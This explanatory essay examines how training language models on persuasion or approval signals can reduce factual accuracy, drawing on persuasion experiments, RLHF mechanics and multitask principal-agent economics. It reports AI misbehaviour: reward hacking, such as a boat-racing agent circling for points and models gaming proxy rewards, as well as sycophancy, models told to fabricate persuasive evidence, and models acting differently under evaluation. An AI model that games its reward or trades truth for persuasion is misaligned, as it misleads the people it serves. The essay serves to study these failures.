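# Why optimizing language models to persuade or please can make them less accurate

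## What is measured and what is not when a model is trained to persuade

Developers shape what a large language model writes by scoring sample answers and making answers like the high-scoring ones more common. The score may measure whether a calculation came out right or how people reacted to the answer. When it measures only how far an answer persuaded or pleased someone, nothing in the training rewards the model for making true claims. In several experiments, models optimized this way made a smaller share of true claims than their unoptimized versions. One explanation comes from an economic theory about workers who have several duties but are paid for only some of them.

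Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with about 42,000 adults in the United Kingdom, many of whom took part more than once. One issue was whether the country should cut its carbon emissions to net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more as a result. A participant rated the policy on three scales from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to win support for the policy without revealing that goal, and then rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation.

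In the second and third experiments, the persuading model drafted 12 replies at each turn (20 in the third experiment). A separate model scored each draft by how much it predicted the draft would change the participant's belief, and the participant saw only the top-scoring draft. The scoring model is a reward model, which learns to predict some signal and then scores new answers. The drafts were not scored for truth, and although the researchers checked the claims for their own analysis, they did not use the results to choose replies.

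Hackenburg and colleagues built the reward model by training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations. They cut each conversation into fragments (the first turn, the first two turns, and so on) and trained the model to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would be. To keep it from overfitting, they also trained it to predict whether the participant gave the latest message a thumbs up, what the participant would write next, and how the participant would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and empathy. None of these predictions measures whether the model's claims were true. The ratings for learning and strength of argument come closest, but an invented statistic that looks precise could raise both.

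### How a signal becomes behaviour

Optimization starts from a base policy, which is the set of probabilities the model assigns to every possible reply to a prompt before anyone optimizes it on the signal. The methods described below shift probability toward replies with high reward, and optimization pressure is how strongly a method does this.

The filter in the persuasion experiments uses best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. It does not change the persuading model itself. N sets the optimization pressure. With N = 1 there is no selection, and as N grows, the chosen answer is more likely to be one the base policy rarely writes.

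Most training alters the model itself. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual recipe. Developers begin with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to those choices, usually on the assumption that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

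P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal rewards give even odds, and a one-point lead gives A a 73% chance. The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes a reply, the reward model scores the whole reply with a single number, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. This repeats over many thousands of prompts.

Without a brake, the model can drift a long way from its starting point in pursuit of reward. Developers therefore subtract a charge for distance, the KL penalty, and maximize

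average reward − β × KL(new policy, base policy)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's distribution of answers has moved from the base policy's. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable the new policy makes a reply than the base policy did, averaged over the replies the new policy writes. A policy that always gives an answer the base policy gave one time in a hundred has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. As Lambert explains, a large β keeps the model near its starting point, and a small β lets it move further from that point to increase reward.

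The policy that strikes the best balance multiplies the base probability of each reply by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This formula has no term for whether a reply is true. Suppose the base policy has only two replies to a prompt. It writes the first 90% of the time and the second 10%, and the second has a reward one point higher. The optimized policy writes the second reply 23% of the time with β = 1, 45% with β = 0.5, and 86% with β = 0.25.

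In reinforcement learning, pressure rises as β falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that KL distance grows throughout training, so pressure also rises with the number of training steps. KL distance also gives a common scale for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-N, which moves the policy by at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.6 for the 12 drafts of the persuasion experiments and 2.0 for the 20. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning needed more KL distance than best-of-N, both to improve answers and to reach the point where further optimization made them worse, but the relation between the reward model's score and the quality it was meant to measure was similar in both. Results from one method are therefore some guide to the other, but best-of-N can only choose among drafts the base policy actually produces, while reinforcement learning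 can arrive at replies the base policy would hardly ever write.

### Accuracy and how researchers score it

Accuracy is the share of a model's checkable claims that are true. If a reply makes ten checkable claims and eight are true, its accuracy is 80%. "The United Kingdom wrote its 2050 target into law in 2019" is checkable and true, but "Net zero is worth the cost" doesn't count as checkable, even though the whole conversation may be about it.

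Honesty, deception, hallucination and sycophancy are related to accuracy but distinct from it. Honesty is saying what one believes. A canvasser who misremembers the year of the law and says 2017 is honest but inaccurate. Deception is trying to make someone believe what one takes to be false, as when a canvasser who knows of no study on heating bills cites one anyway. In one group of conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues told the model to make up evidence whenever that would persuade better than the truth. A hallucination is a false or baseless statement that a model produces with no apparent aim to mislead, such as the title of a non-existent report in answer to an ordinary request for sources. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's view even when it is false, as when a user wrongly writes that the target date is 2040 and the model replies that this is right.

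Honesty and deception depend on belief and intent, and researchers disagree about whether a language model has either. Researchers can measure accuracy without settling this, because an invented study lowers accuracy whether the model was deceiving, hallucinating or humouring the user. But accuracy misses some of what people object to in a misleading message. A canvasser can mention the one year in which bills fell, leave out the years in which they rose, and score 100%. Misleading people with statements that are each true is called paltering, and checking each claim separately will not detect it.

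Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to score the accuracy of 668,823 messages in two stages. The model first extracted every checkable claim, with enough context, such as the country, period and source, to be understood on its own. It skipped common knowledge and produced 466,769 claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search then looked up each claim and rated it from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short justification and links to its sources. For the headline figures, the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, calculated the share of accurate claims in each conversation, and averaged those shares. They excluded conversations without checkable claims.

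To test the automatic ratings, the team hired two professional fact-checkers to rate 198 messages, chosen to vary widely in accuracy and number of claims. The humans' average claim count correlated with the automatic count at 0.87, and their average accuracy score correlated with the automatic score at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. This is good evidence that the procedure can distinguish more accurate messages from less accurate ones. It is weaker evidence that the scores are right in absolute terms, because a checker that marked everything ten points too low would produce the same correlation. Such a uniform error would cancel out in a comparison of two versions of a model. But if the automatic search tended to miss sources for obscure but true claims, a version that made many such claims would look less accurate than it was, and that error would not cancel out. All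 198 messages also came from a single model, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so we can only infer that the automatic and human ratings would agree similarly for other models.

### Principals, agents and two kinds of signal

Economists call the party that sets a reward the principal and the party that responds to it the agent. Problems arise when the principal cannot observe everything it cares about. For example, a restaurant owner who lets tips make up much of a waiter's income gets friendly service, but the waiter may also pour extra-large glasses of wine at the restaurant's expense, because the tip depends on the diner's pleasure, not the owner's profit.

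When someone optimizes a language model, the principal is whoever chooses the reward, such as a developer, a retailer or a political campaign. The model is the agent, and its reward is a number that takes the place of a worker's wage. Calling the model an agent means only that its behaviour changes with the reward, and implies nothing about what it wants. The qualities of an answer that affect the reward are its measured dimensions, and the rest are unmeasured. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes a worse guide to what it stands for once people optimize for it.

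Two kinds of signal matter for accuracy. A persuasion signal measures how much a message changed its audience's beliefs, purchases or votes. An approval signal measures how much a rater or user liked an answer, through a thumbs up, a star rating or a choice between two replies. Developers can also infer approval from behaviour, such as how long someone stays on a page. Persuasion and approval can differ, because a person may like a message that doesn't change their mind or resent one that does. The reward model in the persuasion experiments learned to predict both, but the researchers were interested in its predictions of persuasion.

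Both signals record a reader's reaction, which depends on how a claim looks to that reader. Accuracy can affect the reaction, since a reader who spots a falsehood may trust the message less and rate it lower. A falsehood that the reader cannot spot carries no penalty, and it may score higher than the truth if it is more striking. Lambert illustrates what a preference can and cannot capture by comparing a request for a poem about an optimistic goldfish with the question of who is president of the United States. There is no correct poem, so it makes sense to consult people's preferences. The question about the president has a right answer, but a rater's choice between two replies takes the same form as a choice between two poems, and the data given to the reward model does not mark the difference. Developers can reward correctness directly where a program can verify the answer, as in much of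 mathematics. An argument for net zero has no single answer to verify, so someone would have to look up each of its claims.

It also matters whether the organization training the model wants accuracy. A company that runs a help desk presumably wants true answers but may have failed to measure whether it gets them. A campaign may care only about votes, in which case the loss of accuracy harms voters and the campaign has no reason to change the model's reward.

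### When a higher signal means lower accuracy

Researchers who study reward models call this general type of decline over-optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe it as the regime in which raising the proxy reward (the reward model's score) strictly lowers the true reward (what people actually prefer). In their account, it happens because the reward model learned people's preferences imperfectly from limited data. They show that the achievable improvement over the base policy grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the allowed KL distance or the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the training data. Once the logarithm is smaller, optimizing harder brings no further gain and risks a loss, while more data increases the achievable improvement. Their experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter model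 stood in for the human raters and supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, closely fitted this law.

More data of the same sort would not fix the accuracy problem, because a reward model that predicted belief change perfectly would still give the same score to a falsehood and a truth that persuade equally well. The extra data could improve the model's predictions of belief change, but belief change would still differ from what the principal or the public would want from an answer.

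However, an unmeasured quality need not fall. As optimization pressure increases from the base policy, the average signal should rise, at least while the reward model predicts it well. Accuracy may rise too, stay level or drop. If it stays level, a principal who wanted better accuracy has not got it but has lost nothing. The question is under what conditions raising the measured signal makes accuracy fall below its starting level.

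In the example of the two replies, suppose the common reply is true and the rare, higher-scoring one is false. Accuracy starts at 90% and falls to 77% at β = 1, 55% at β = 0.5 and 14% at β = 0.25. If both replies are equally accurate, changing β has no effect on accuracy. In general, for a policy of this form, a small increase in pressure, measured as 1/β, changes average accuracy in proportion to the covariance between accuracy and reward among the replies the model currently writes. Accuracy falls when less accurate replies tend to score higher, and does not change when accuracy and reward are unrelated. Real training only approximates this ideal and can damage a model in other ways. But leaving accuracy out of the reward is not enough by itself to lower accuracy. Explaining a fall therefore requires a reason why less accurate replies would score higher, or something else in the training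 that makes the model less accurate.

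## The economic theory of agents with several tasks

Economists have studied a similar problem in workplaces. When an employer starts paying extra for one of a worker's duties, the worker may do less of another duty, even though the terms for that duty have not changed.

The standard model comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). One of its examples is a dispute over whether to pay schoolteachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to drill the basic skills in the tests and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing. Another example is a factory worker on piece rates, a set amount for each item. If the employer can count the items but can't easily judge their quality, the worker may make more items of lower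 quality. If the employer secures the quality some other way, the worker may still mistreat the shared machines. In both examples, pay affects how hard people work and how they divide their attention among their duties. Earlier models left out this division of attention because they gave the worker only one task.

### The model

The agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, and these amounts form the effort vector e = (e1, e2, …, en). For a teacher, e1 might be effort on the basic skills in the test and e2 effort on reasoning. The agent bears a private cost, C(e), which expresses fatigue, boredom and lost time in money. The principal receives a benefit, B(e). Roughly, each further unit of effort costs the agent more than the one before (C is strictly convex) and benefits the principal less (B is strictly concave).

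The principal does not see the efforts. It sees signals, such as test scores, and in the simplest version each signal is one effort plus random noise:

xi = ei + εi

The noise εi follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σi². In a test score, the noise might come from students having flu on the day of the exam. A large variance means the signal is a poor guide to effort, and an infinite variance means the principal cannot measure the task at all.

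The principal pays a fixed salary s plus a reward αi for each unit of signal i:

w = s + α1x1 + α2x2 + … + αnxn

This wage is linear, meaning that each extra unit of a signal earns the same amount. Holmstrom's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), explains why this is reasonable with the example of a salesperson who earns a bonus for passing a monthly target. If she is far short of the target near the end of the month, or has already passed it, she may delay sales until the next month. She gains nothing by doing so under a linear wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom had earlier proved that a linear wage is optimal under the same assumptions about noise and attitudes to risk when the agent adjusts its effort continuously and can see its results so far.

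The agent dislikes uncertain pay, and a number r measures how much. Its certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum that it would value as highly as the uncertain wage after allowing for the cost of effort. If the noise in each signal is independent of the noise in the others, this is

CE = s + Σ αi·ei − C(e) − ½·r·Σ αi²·σi²

Σ means a sum over all the tasks. The last term is the risk premium, the amount the agent would give up to make their pay certain. For example, an agent with r = 0.02 whose pay has a standard deviation of £10 would give up £1.

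The principal is indifferent to risk and expects a profit of B(e) − s − Σ αi·ei. Adding this to the agent's certainty equivalent gives their joint surplus:

B(e) − C(e) − ½·r·Σ αi²·σi²

The wage payments cancel out because they only move money from one party to the other. The principal can therefore choose the rewards that maximize the joint surplus and use the salary s to divide it. But it cannot choose the efforts directly. The agent will respond to any rewards with the efforts that maximize Σ αi·ei − C(e).

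### The best reward when one task cannot be measured

Suppose there are two tasks and the principal has a signal only for task 1. It cannot base a reward on task 2, so it chooses only the size of α1.

The answer depends on the effects of small changes in effort. Let C1 and C2 be the marginal costs to the agent of the efforts e1 and e2 on the two tasks, and let B1 and B2 be the marginal benefits to the principal. C11 is the rate at which C1 rises with e1, C22 is the rate at which C2 rises with e2, and C12 is the rate at which effort on either task raises the marginal cost of the other.

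The agent adds effort to task 1 until its marginal cost equals the reward, so C1 = α1. Task 2 earns no reward, so the agent adds effort to it only until the marginal cost reaches zero, so C2 = 0. The agent may still put some effort into task 2. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume, for example, that teachers would teach some reasoning without extra pay, perhaps because they like doing it.

Suppose the principal raises α1 slightly. To keep C2 at zero, the agent must change e2 by −C12/C22 for each unit it adds to e1. C1 then rises by C11 − C12²/C22 for each extra unit of e1, and the reward must rise by the same amount to induce that unit. Strict convexity makes this quantity positive, so a higher reward always increases effort on the measured task.

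Each extra unit of e1 therefore has three effects on the joint surplus. It adds B1 − α1, the benefit to the principal less the marginal cost to the agent. It changes the benefit from task 2 by −B2·C12/C22. And because the reward had to rise, it increases the risk premium by r·σ1²·α1·(C11 − C12²/C22). At the best reward these effects add up to zero, which gives

α1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·σ1²·(C11 − C12²/C22))

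Holmstrom and Milgrom obtain the same expression from a general formula for any number of tasks by letting the variance of the second signal become infinite.

The numerator is the value of one more unit of effort on task 1, net of its effect on task 2. B1 is the direct benefit, C12/C22 is the effort that task 2 loses, and B2 is the value of each lost unit. The denominator reduces the reward to limit the agent's risk. It grows with the agent's dislike of risk (r), the noise in the signal (σ1²), and C11 − C12²/C22, which is large when the agent barely responds to rewards. In that case, a larger reward would expose the agent to more risk without changing their effort much.

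Suppose that B1, B2, C11, C22 and r·σ1² all equal 1. The best reward is 0.5 if effort on one task has no effect on the cost of the other (C12 = 0), 0.29 if C12 = 0.5, and 0.86 if C12 = −0.5. If C12 = 0.5 and task 2 is worth three times as much as task 1, the formula gives a negative reward, which is a fine for good results on a task that the principal values. Agents can usually do badly on purpose without extra effort, so a fine would achieve little. As Holmstrom and Milgrom point out, the best reward can then be zero even when the signal for task 1 is perfectly reliable.

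The argument holds even if the agent does not dislike risk. In a model with one task, dislike of risk is the only reason to keep the reward below B1. Without it, the principal could pay the agent the full value of its output and let it decide how hard to work. With two tasks and r = 0, the formula becomes α1 = B1 − B2·C12/C22, which is still below B1 whenever C12 and B2 are positive. The principal cannot pay the agent the full value of its work because it cannot measure the part that comes from task 2. Applying the theory to language models therefore does not require settling whether a model dislikes risk.

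### Substitutes and complements

Two tasks are substitutes in the agent's cost function if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other (C12 > 0), and complements if it lowers that cost (C12 < 0). Tasks that compete for the same hours are usually substitutes, since a teacher who has spent the afternoon on drill has to give up an evening to plan a discussion. As an example of complements, preparing a lesson on fractions may make it easier to devise a problem that requires students to reason about them.

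When e1 rises by one unit, e2 changes by −C12/C22. Because C22 is always positive, rewarding task 1 reduces effort on task 2 if the tasks are substitutes (C12 > 0) and increases it if they are complements (C12 < 0), which gives the principal an extra reason to reward task 1. This response does not depend on whether the principal wants both tasks done. A school may consider basic skills useless without reasoning, but if the two compete for the teacher's time, paying for basic skills will still reduce the teaching of reasoning.

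Experiments with teachers' pay have found effects in both directions. Muralidharan (2011) reports a five-year randomized trial in government-run rural primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Students who completed all five years in schools where individual teachers could earn bonuses scored 0.54 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.35 higher in language than students in the control schools. They also scored 0.52 higher in science and 0.30 higher in social studies, two subjects for which their teachers earned no bonus. Complementary tasks would produce this pattern. But students who read and calculate better may learn more science without any extra effort from the teacher, so the scores alone don't establish the sign of C12.

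*Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2022) compared pay based on test scores with pay based on subjective evaluations in Pakistani schools. Under the test-score scheme, outcomes other than test scores were worse and the quality of teaching fell. This is closer to what opponents of test-based pay had feared. The sign of C12 seems to depend on the tasks and the people doing them, so it should be measured in each setting rather than assumed.

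### When a fixed wage is best

Tasks are perfect substitutes if the agent's cost depends only on its total effort across them. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a reward for finishing on time, even though delays are common and can be very disruptive.

Let e1 be the builder's effort on finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and e2 the effort on courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, which the homeowner cannot. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if e2 is zero, and that the builder is happy to work up to a certain total and dislikes only the work beyond it.

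With a fixed wage, the builder works up to that total. Since he doesn't mind how he divides his effort, he is willing to follow the homeowner's wishes, and the job is worth something. If the homeowner adds any reward for finishing on time, however small, the builder moves all his effort to punctuality, because it earns him extra money and is no harder for him than courtesy and attention to detail. The job then becomes worthless. If the homeowner instead penalizes punctuality, the builder puts no effort into it and works less in total. A fixed wage is therefore better than any reward or penalty, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

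Commercial construction contracts often do reward finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is because commercial buildings are more standardized, so buyers can specify the quality they want and check it. They also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners often change the design during the work, which makes any deadline meaningless.

The result is stark because its assumptions are extreme. If the tasks are imperfect substitutes, the best reward may be low but not zero. If the principal has even a poor measure of the neglected task, it can reward both tasks. Holmstrom writes that a principal can encourage a task that is hard to measure by rewarding the agent on whatever measure of it exists, or by lowering the reward on the tasks that compete with it. Someone training a language model could likewise use a weaker reward.

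### An example with persuasion and accuracy

Suppose that an agent can put effort e1 into persuasion and e2 into accuracy, at a cost of

½(e1² + e2²) + γ·e1·e2

The number γ, which lies between −1 and 1, is this example's C12. The tasks are substitutes if γ is positive and complements if it is negative. The principal gives a reward α for each unit of effort on persuasion and nothing for accuracy, but the agent cares somewhat about accuracy and values each unit of effort on it at m. Bénabou and Tirole (2016) use the same cost function in *Bonus Culture* to study bonuses in banks and other firms. They say that a motive like m may be a real wish to do the right thing, or a fear of disgrace or legal liability.

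The agent maximizes α·e1 + m·e2 minus the cost. It adds effort to each task until the marginal cost equals the marginal gain:

e1 + γ·e2 = α

e2 + γ·e1 = m

Solving the two equations gives

e1 = (α − γm) / (1 − γ²)

e2 = (m − γα) / (1 − γ²)

The table shows the efforts for m = 1 as the reward for persuasion rises.

| Reward α | Persuasion effort (γ = 0.5) | Accuracy effort (γ = 0.5) | Persuasion effort (γ = −0.5) | Accuracy effort (γ = −0.5) |
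|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

When the tasks are substitutes, quadrupling the reward for persuasion from 0.5 to 2 reduces accuracy effort to zero, because work on persuasion makes work on accuracy more burdensome. The agent still cares about accuracy as much as before, and it has not run out of energy, since its total effort doubles from 1 to 2. When the tasks are complements, the same increase in the reward raises accuracy effort from 1.67 to 2.67. If γ = 0, accuracy effort stays at 1 whatever the reward.

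With a stronger motive (m = 2), and with γ = 0.5 and α = 2, the agent would put 1.33 units of effort into accuracy instead of none. When the tasks are substitutes, an agent with no such motive (m = 0) would put no effort into accuracy at any reward, so a reward could not reduce that effort.

Suppose each unit of either kind of effort is worth 2 to the principal and the agent doesn't mind risk. With γ = 0.5, the formula for the best reward gives α = 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the agent then divides its effort equally between the two tasks. A principal who ignored accuracy would set α = 2 and get no accuracy. But a principal may know the best reward and still pay more. In the model of Bénabou and Tirole, employers compete for talented staff but cannot see who is talented. Large bonuses appeal most to productive workers, so employers raise bonuses beyond the level that best balances the two tasks.

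### A test in Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, China. The workers did simple jobs, such as packing clocks, alarms and GPS devices or fitting their components. Their managers recorded how much each person produced but inspected at most 5% of the items and did not trace faults to individuals. The researchers hired inspectors to check every item and note who had made it. The workers did not know about these inspections or the experiment.

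The researchers first measured each worker's baseline output over three to eight hours of normal work. In one later round, workers could earn a bonus for every item above an hourly target that averaged 24% above their baseline output. The bonuses came to about 40% of base pay. In another round, workers received only a letter of encouragement. The order of these two rounds was random, with half of the workers getting the bonus round first.

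The bonus raised hourly output by 25.6% over the baseline, and the letter alone raised it by 9.4%. The researchers measured quality by the defect rate, the number of defects divided by the largest number the worker could have made. It averaged 0.9% in the baseline round, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. When the researchers compared each worker with their own baseline, the bonus increased defects, while the letter had no detectable effect on them. A smaller share of the work done under the bonus was sound, but defects were rare enough that workers still made more sound items per hour.

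Hong and colleagues' main estimate is that the defect rate was 72% higher with the bonus than with the letter. This probably overstates the change, because they analysed the logarithm of the defect rate, and about a quarter of the hourly records had no defects. Zero has no logarithm, so they added a tiny number to every rate, which makes a change from no defects to one look like an enormous proportional increase. In the raw averages, the rate was about a third higher with the bonus, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The direction of the effect is more certain, because the researchers found the same pattern when they analysed the defect rate itself.

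The results also varied with workers' normal pay scheme. Among those on a fixed hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29 percentage points more than the letter did, and defects rose sharply. Among those already on piece rates, it raised output by only 3.7 points more, and defects did not rise significantly. The published version of *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) likewise reports a statistically significant trade-off only for workers on a fixed wage. The theory predicts such a difference under some added assumptions about costs, mainly that the marginal cost of effort rises more and more steeply as effort increases. Workers on piece rates have already shifted effort towards quantity, and the same extra reward changes behaviour less when effort starts from a higher level. But the researchers did not assign the normal pay schemes at random. Workers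 on piece rates were at different firms and often did different jobs, which could also explain the difference.

### The premises of the theory

The theory rests on seven premises, but effort on the unmeasured task may still fall in a case that violates one of them.

1. The principal values both tasks and is free to choose the reward. The formula for the best reward depends on this premise, but the agent's response does not. Effort on accuracy can fall whether or not the principal wants accuracy.

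2. The reward is linear, the noise is normal, and the agent's attitude to risk has the mathematical form that Holmstrom and Milgrom chose. These assumptions determine the size of the best reward. The direction in which effort moves depends on the cost function.

3. The agent loses nothing if it neglects the unmeasured task. Employers who can see poor quality may punish it even when the pay scheme doesn't mention it. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is why many earlier studies found little or no trade-off. They cite a well-known study of workers who fitted car windshields on piece rates and had to refit any defective ones at their own cost.

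4. The signal responds only to effort on its own task. Holmstrom also analyses cases in which the agent can raise the signal by doing something worthless. At the American bank Wells Fargo, managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. Their measured sales rose because of the false accounts. A principal who faces this kind of manipulation should also weaken the reward, but the harm can occur even if honest work on one task leaves the cost of the other unchanged.

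5. Something other than the reward sustains effort on the unmeasured task before the reward begins. In the example this was the motive m. Without it, effort starts at zero and cannot fall.

6. The agent adjusts its efforts to the reward. In the model it knows how its pay depends on the signals and chooses the efforts that leave it best off. The factory workers had a letter telling them the target and the bonus rate.

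7. Effort has a cost to the agent, and effort on the measured task raises the marginal cost of the unmeasured one. For a factory worker the cost might be fatigue or the trouble of taking care, and working faster makes care harder. Without a cost that links the two tasks in this way, a reward for one gives the agent no reason to do less of the other.

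## Does a language model have effort to allocate?

The economic theory depends on a cost of effort that links the two tasks. A language model doesn't tire or earn wages, so the theory applies to it only if something else links the tasks in the same way.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function to an incomplete contract, one that leaves out some of the circumstances or duties that matter to the parties. People leave gaps in contracts because they can't foresee everything, because drafting takes time, or because no court could verify whether someone had met a term. Reward designers leave gaps for similar reasons. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points instead of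 finishing the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat rewards for several tasks as one case of this problem. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for accommodating other drivers. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, the designer may then do best to reward speed less strongly than they could.

They also describe a difference between people and machines. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but she walks around it because she might otherwise have to pay for the damage, lose her reputation or feel guilty. A robot with the same reward has no such reason to avoid the vase. The economic theory assumes that an agent loses nothing by neglecting the unmeasured task. That is often false of employees but closer to true of a model in training, where the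 only penalties are those the developer builds in. A model may have picked up careful habits from human writing, but a reward that doesn't measure those habits does nothing to preserve them.

### What happens to the qualities left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns the comparison into a mathematical model. The principal values L attributes of the world, but the reward covers only J of them. Resources are limited, and once the system reaches the limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

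Their example is a service that ranks content for its users. The designer measures the service's value as the sum of four numbers, one each for advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of these numbers cannot add up to more than 100. The reward covers only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and diversity and well-being are at zero.

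Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, every attribute outside the reward ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. They also give conditions under which the principal's total utility eventually falls below any chosen level. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough must make the state either impossible or undesirable, and some attribute outside the reward must be able to fall far enough.

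These results assume that optimization runs to its end. Developers who use a KL penalty stop it earlier, perhaps while the total is still rising. The results also depend on the starting point. If diversity and well-being had started at 4, the total would have been 10 and some resources would have been unused, so even the final 14.1 would be an improvement.

### A fixed budget in place of a cost

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the economic theory directly to models trained on human preferences. It replaces the cost of effort with a fixed budget B, which the model divides among the N qualities of an answer. The evaluation covers only K of these qualities. Effort ei on quality i produces an amount gi(ei) of that quality, and each further unit of effort adds less than the one before.

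The principal gives quality i a weight wi. If the evaluation covers that quality, it adds a reward weight ri. A number λ between 0 and 1, which Wang and Huang call the alignment gap, measures how far the reward drives the model's behaviour. The rest comes from the principal's own weights, which the model has absorbed to some extent. The model then divides its budget as if each quality had this effective weight:

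evaluated quality: λ·ri + (1 − λ)·wi

unevaluated quality: (1 − λ)·wi

Their Proposition 1 compares this division of effort with the one that would be best for the principal. An unevaluated quality never gets more effort than it would under the best division, and it gets strictly less if all qualities respond to effort in the same way and each receives some. The principal always gets less total value than under the best division.

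The proof uses the ratio of effective weight to true weight, which is 1 − λ for every unevaluated quality and higher for every evaluated one. At the model's best division of effort, moving a little effort from one quality to another brings no gain. If an unevaluated quality received more effort than in the ideal division, the return on further effort there would be lower, and every other quality would also need more than its ideal effort to bring its return down to match. Total effort would then exceed the budget, so no unevaluated quality can receive more than its ideal effort.

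Suppose the principal values two qualities of an answer, persuasion and accuracy, equally (both weights are 1). Let g(e) = √e, B = 1 and λ = 0.5, and suppose the evaluation puts a reward weight of 1 on persuasion and ignores accuracy. The effective weights are then 1 for persuasion and 0.5 for accuracy. Because g is a square root, the best division of the budget under these weights is proportional to their squares, so persuasion gets 80% and accuracy 20%. The principal's ideal division would give each 50%. The table shows how the result depends on λ and the budget.

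| Alignment gap λ | Budget share for accuracy | Amount of accuracy, B = 1 | Amount of accuracy, B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the ideal) | 50% | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.67 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Wang and Huang call the ratio of effective to true weight the distortion index, Di. In the example it is 1 for persuasion and 0.5 for accuracy. They propose that developers calculate it before releasing a model. Developers would find the reward weights by measuring how the reward model's score responds to each quality, and the principal's weights by asking experts or users. The index would then rank the qualities by their risk of neglect. To estimate λ, Wang and Huang propose comparing the model's behaviour with and without evaluation. That may be difficult, because a trained model can behave the same way whether or not anyone is scoring it.

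They also state that an evaluated quality with an index below 1 gets less effort than in the ideal. This is wrong because under a fixed budget only the relative sizes of the indices matter. If the reward weight on persuasion were 0.9, its index would be 0.95, yet persuasion would still get 78% of the budget because the index for accuracy is only 0.5.

### Too little accuracy, or less than before

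Proposition 1 compares the trained model with an ideal, not with the same model before training. The two comparisons agree only if the model already divided its effort ideally before training, and there is no reason to expect that. If the model put 10% of its effort into accuracy before training and 20% after, its accuracy would rise from 0.32 to 0.45 but remain below the ideal 0.71.

Training can also enlarge the budget, for instance by making answers longer. If the budget in the example triples, accuracy still gets only 20% of it but reaches 0.77, which is above the original ideal of 0.71 but below the larger budget's ideal of 1.22. Under-investment in accuracy therefore leads to a decline in accuracy only if a further condition holds.

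Other theorists use different baselines. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare the outcome with the initial state, so their result does concern decline. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares the outcome with what an agent would achieve if it knew nothing about its environment or the designer's preferences. Such an agent would be useless but do little harm. The paper gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective does much worse than this baseline, while an agent with suitably limited capabilities does better.

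In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, against reward models of similar size. They used the scores of two larger reward models as their standard of true quality. Those scores rose and then levelled off rather than collapsing, but between 41% and 66% of the gain in the training reward was not matched by a gain in the larger models' scores.

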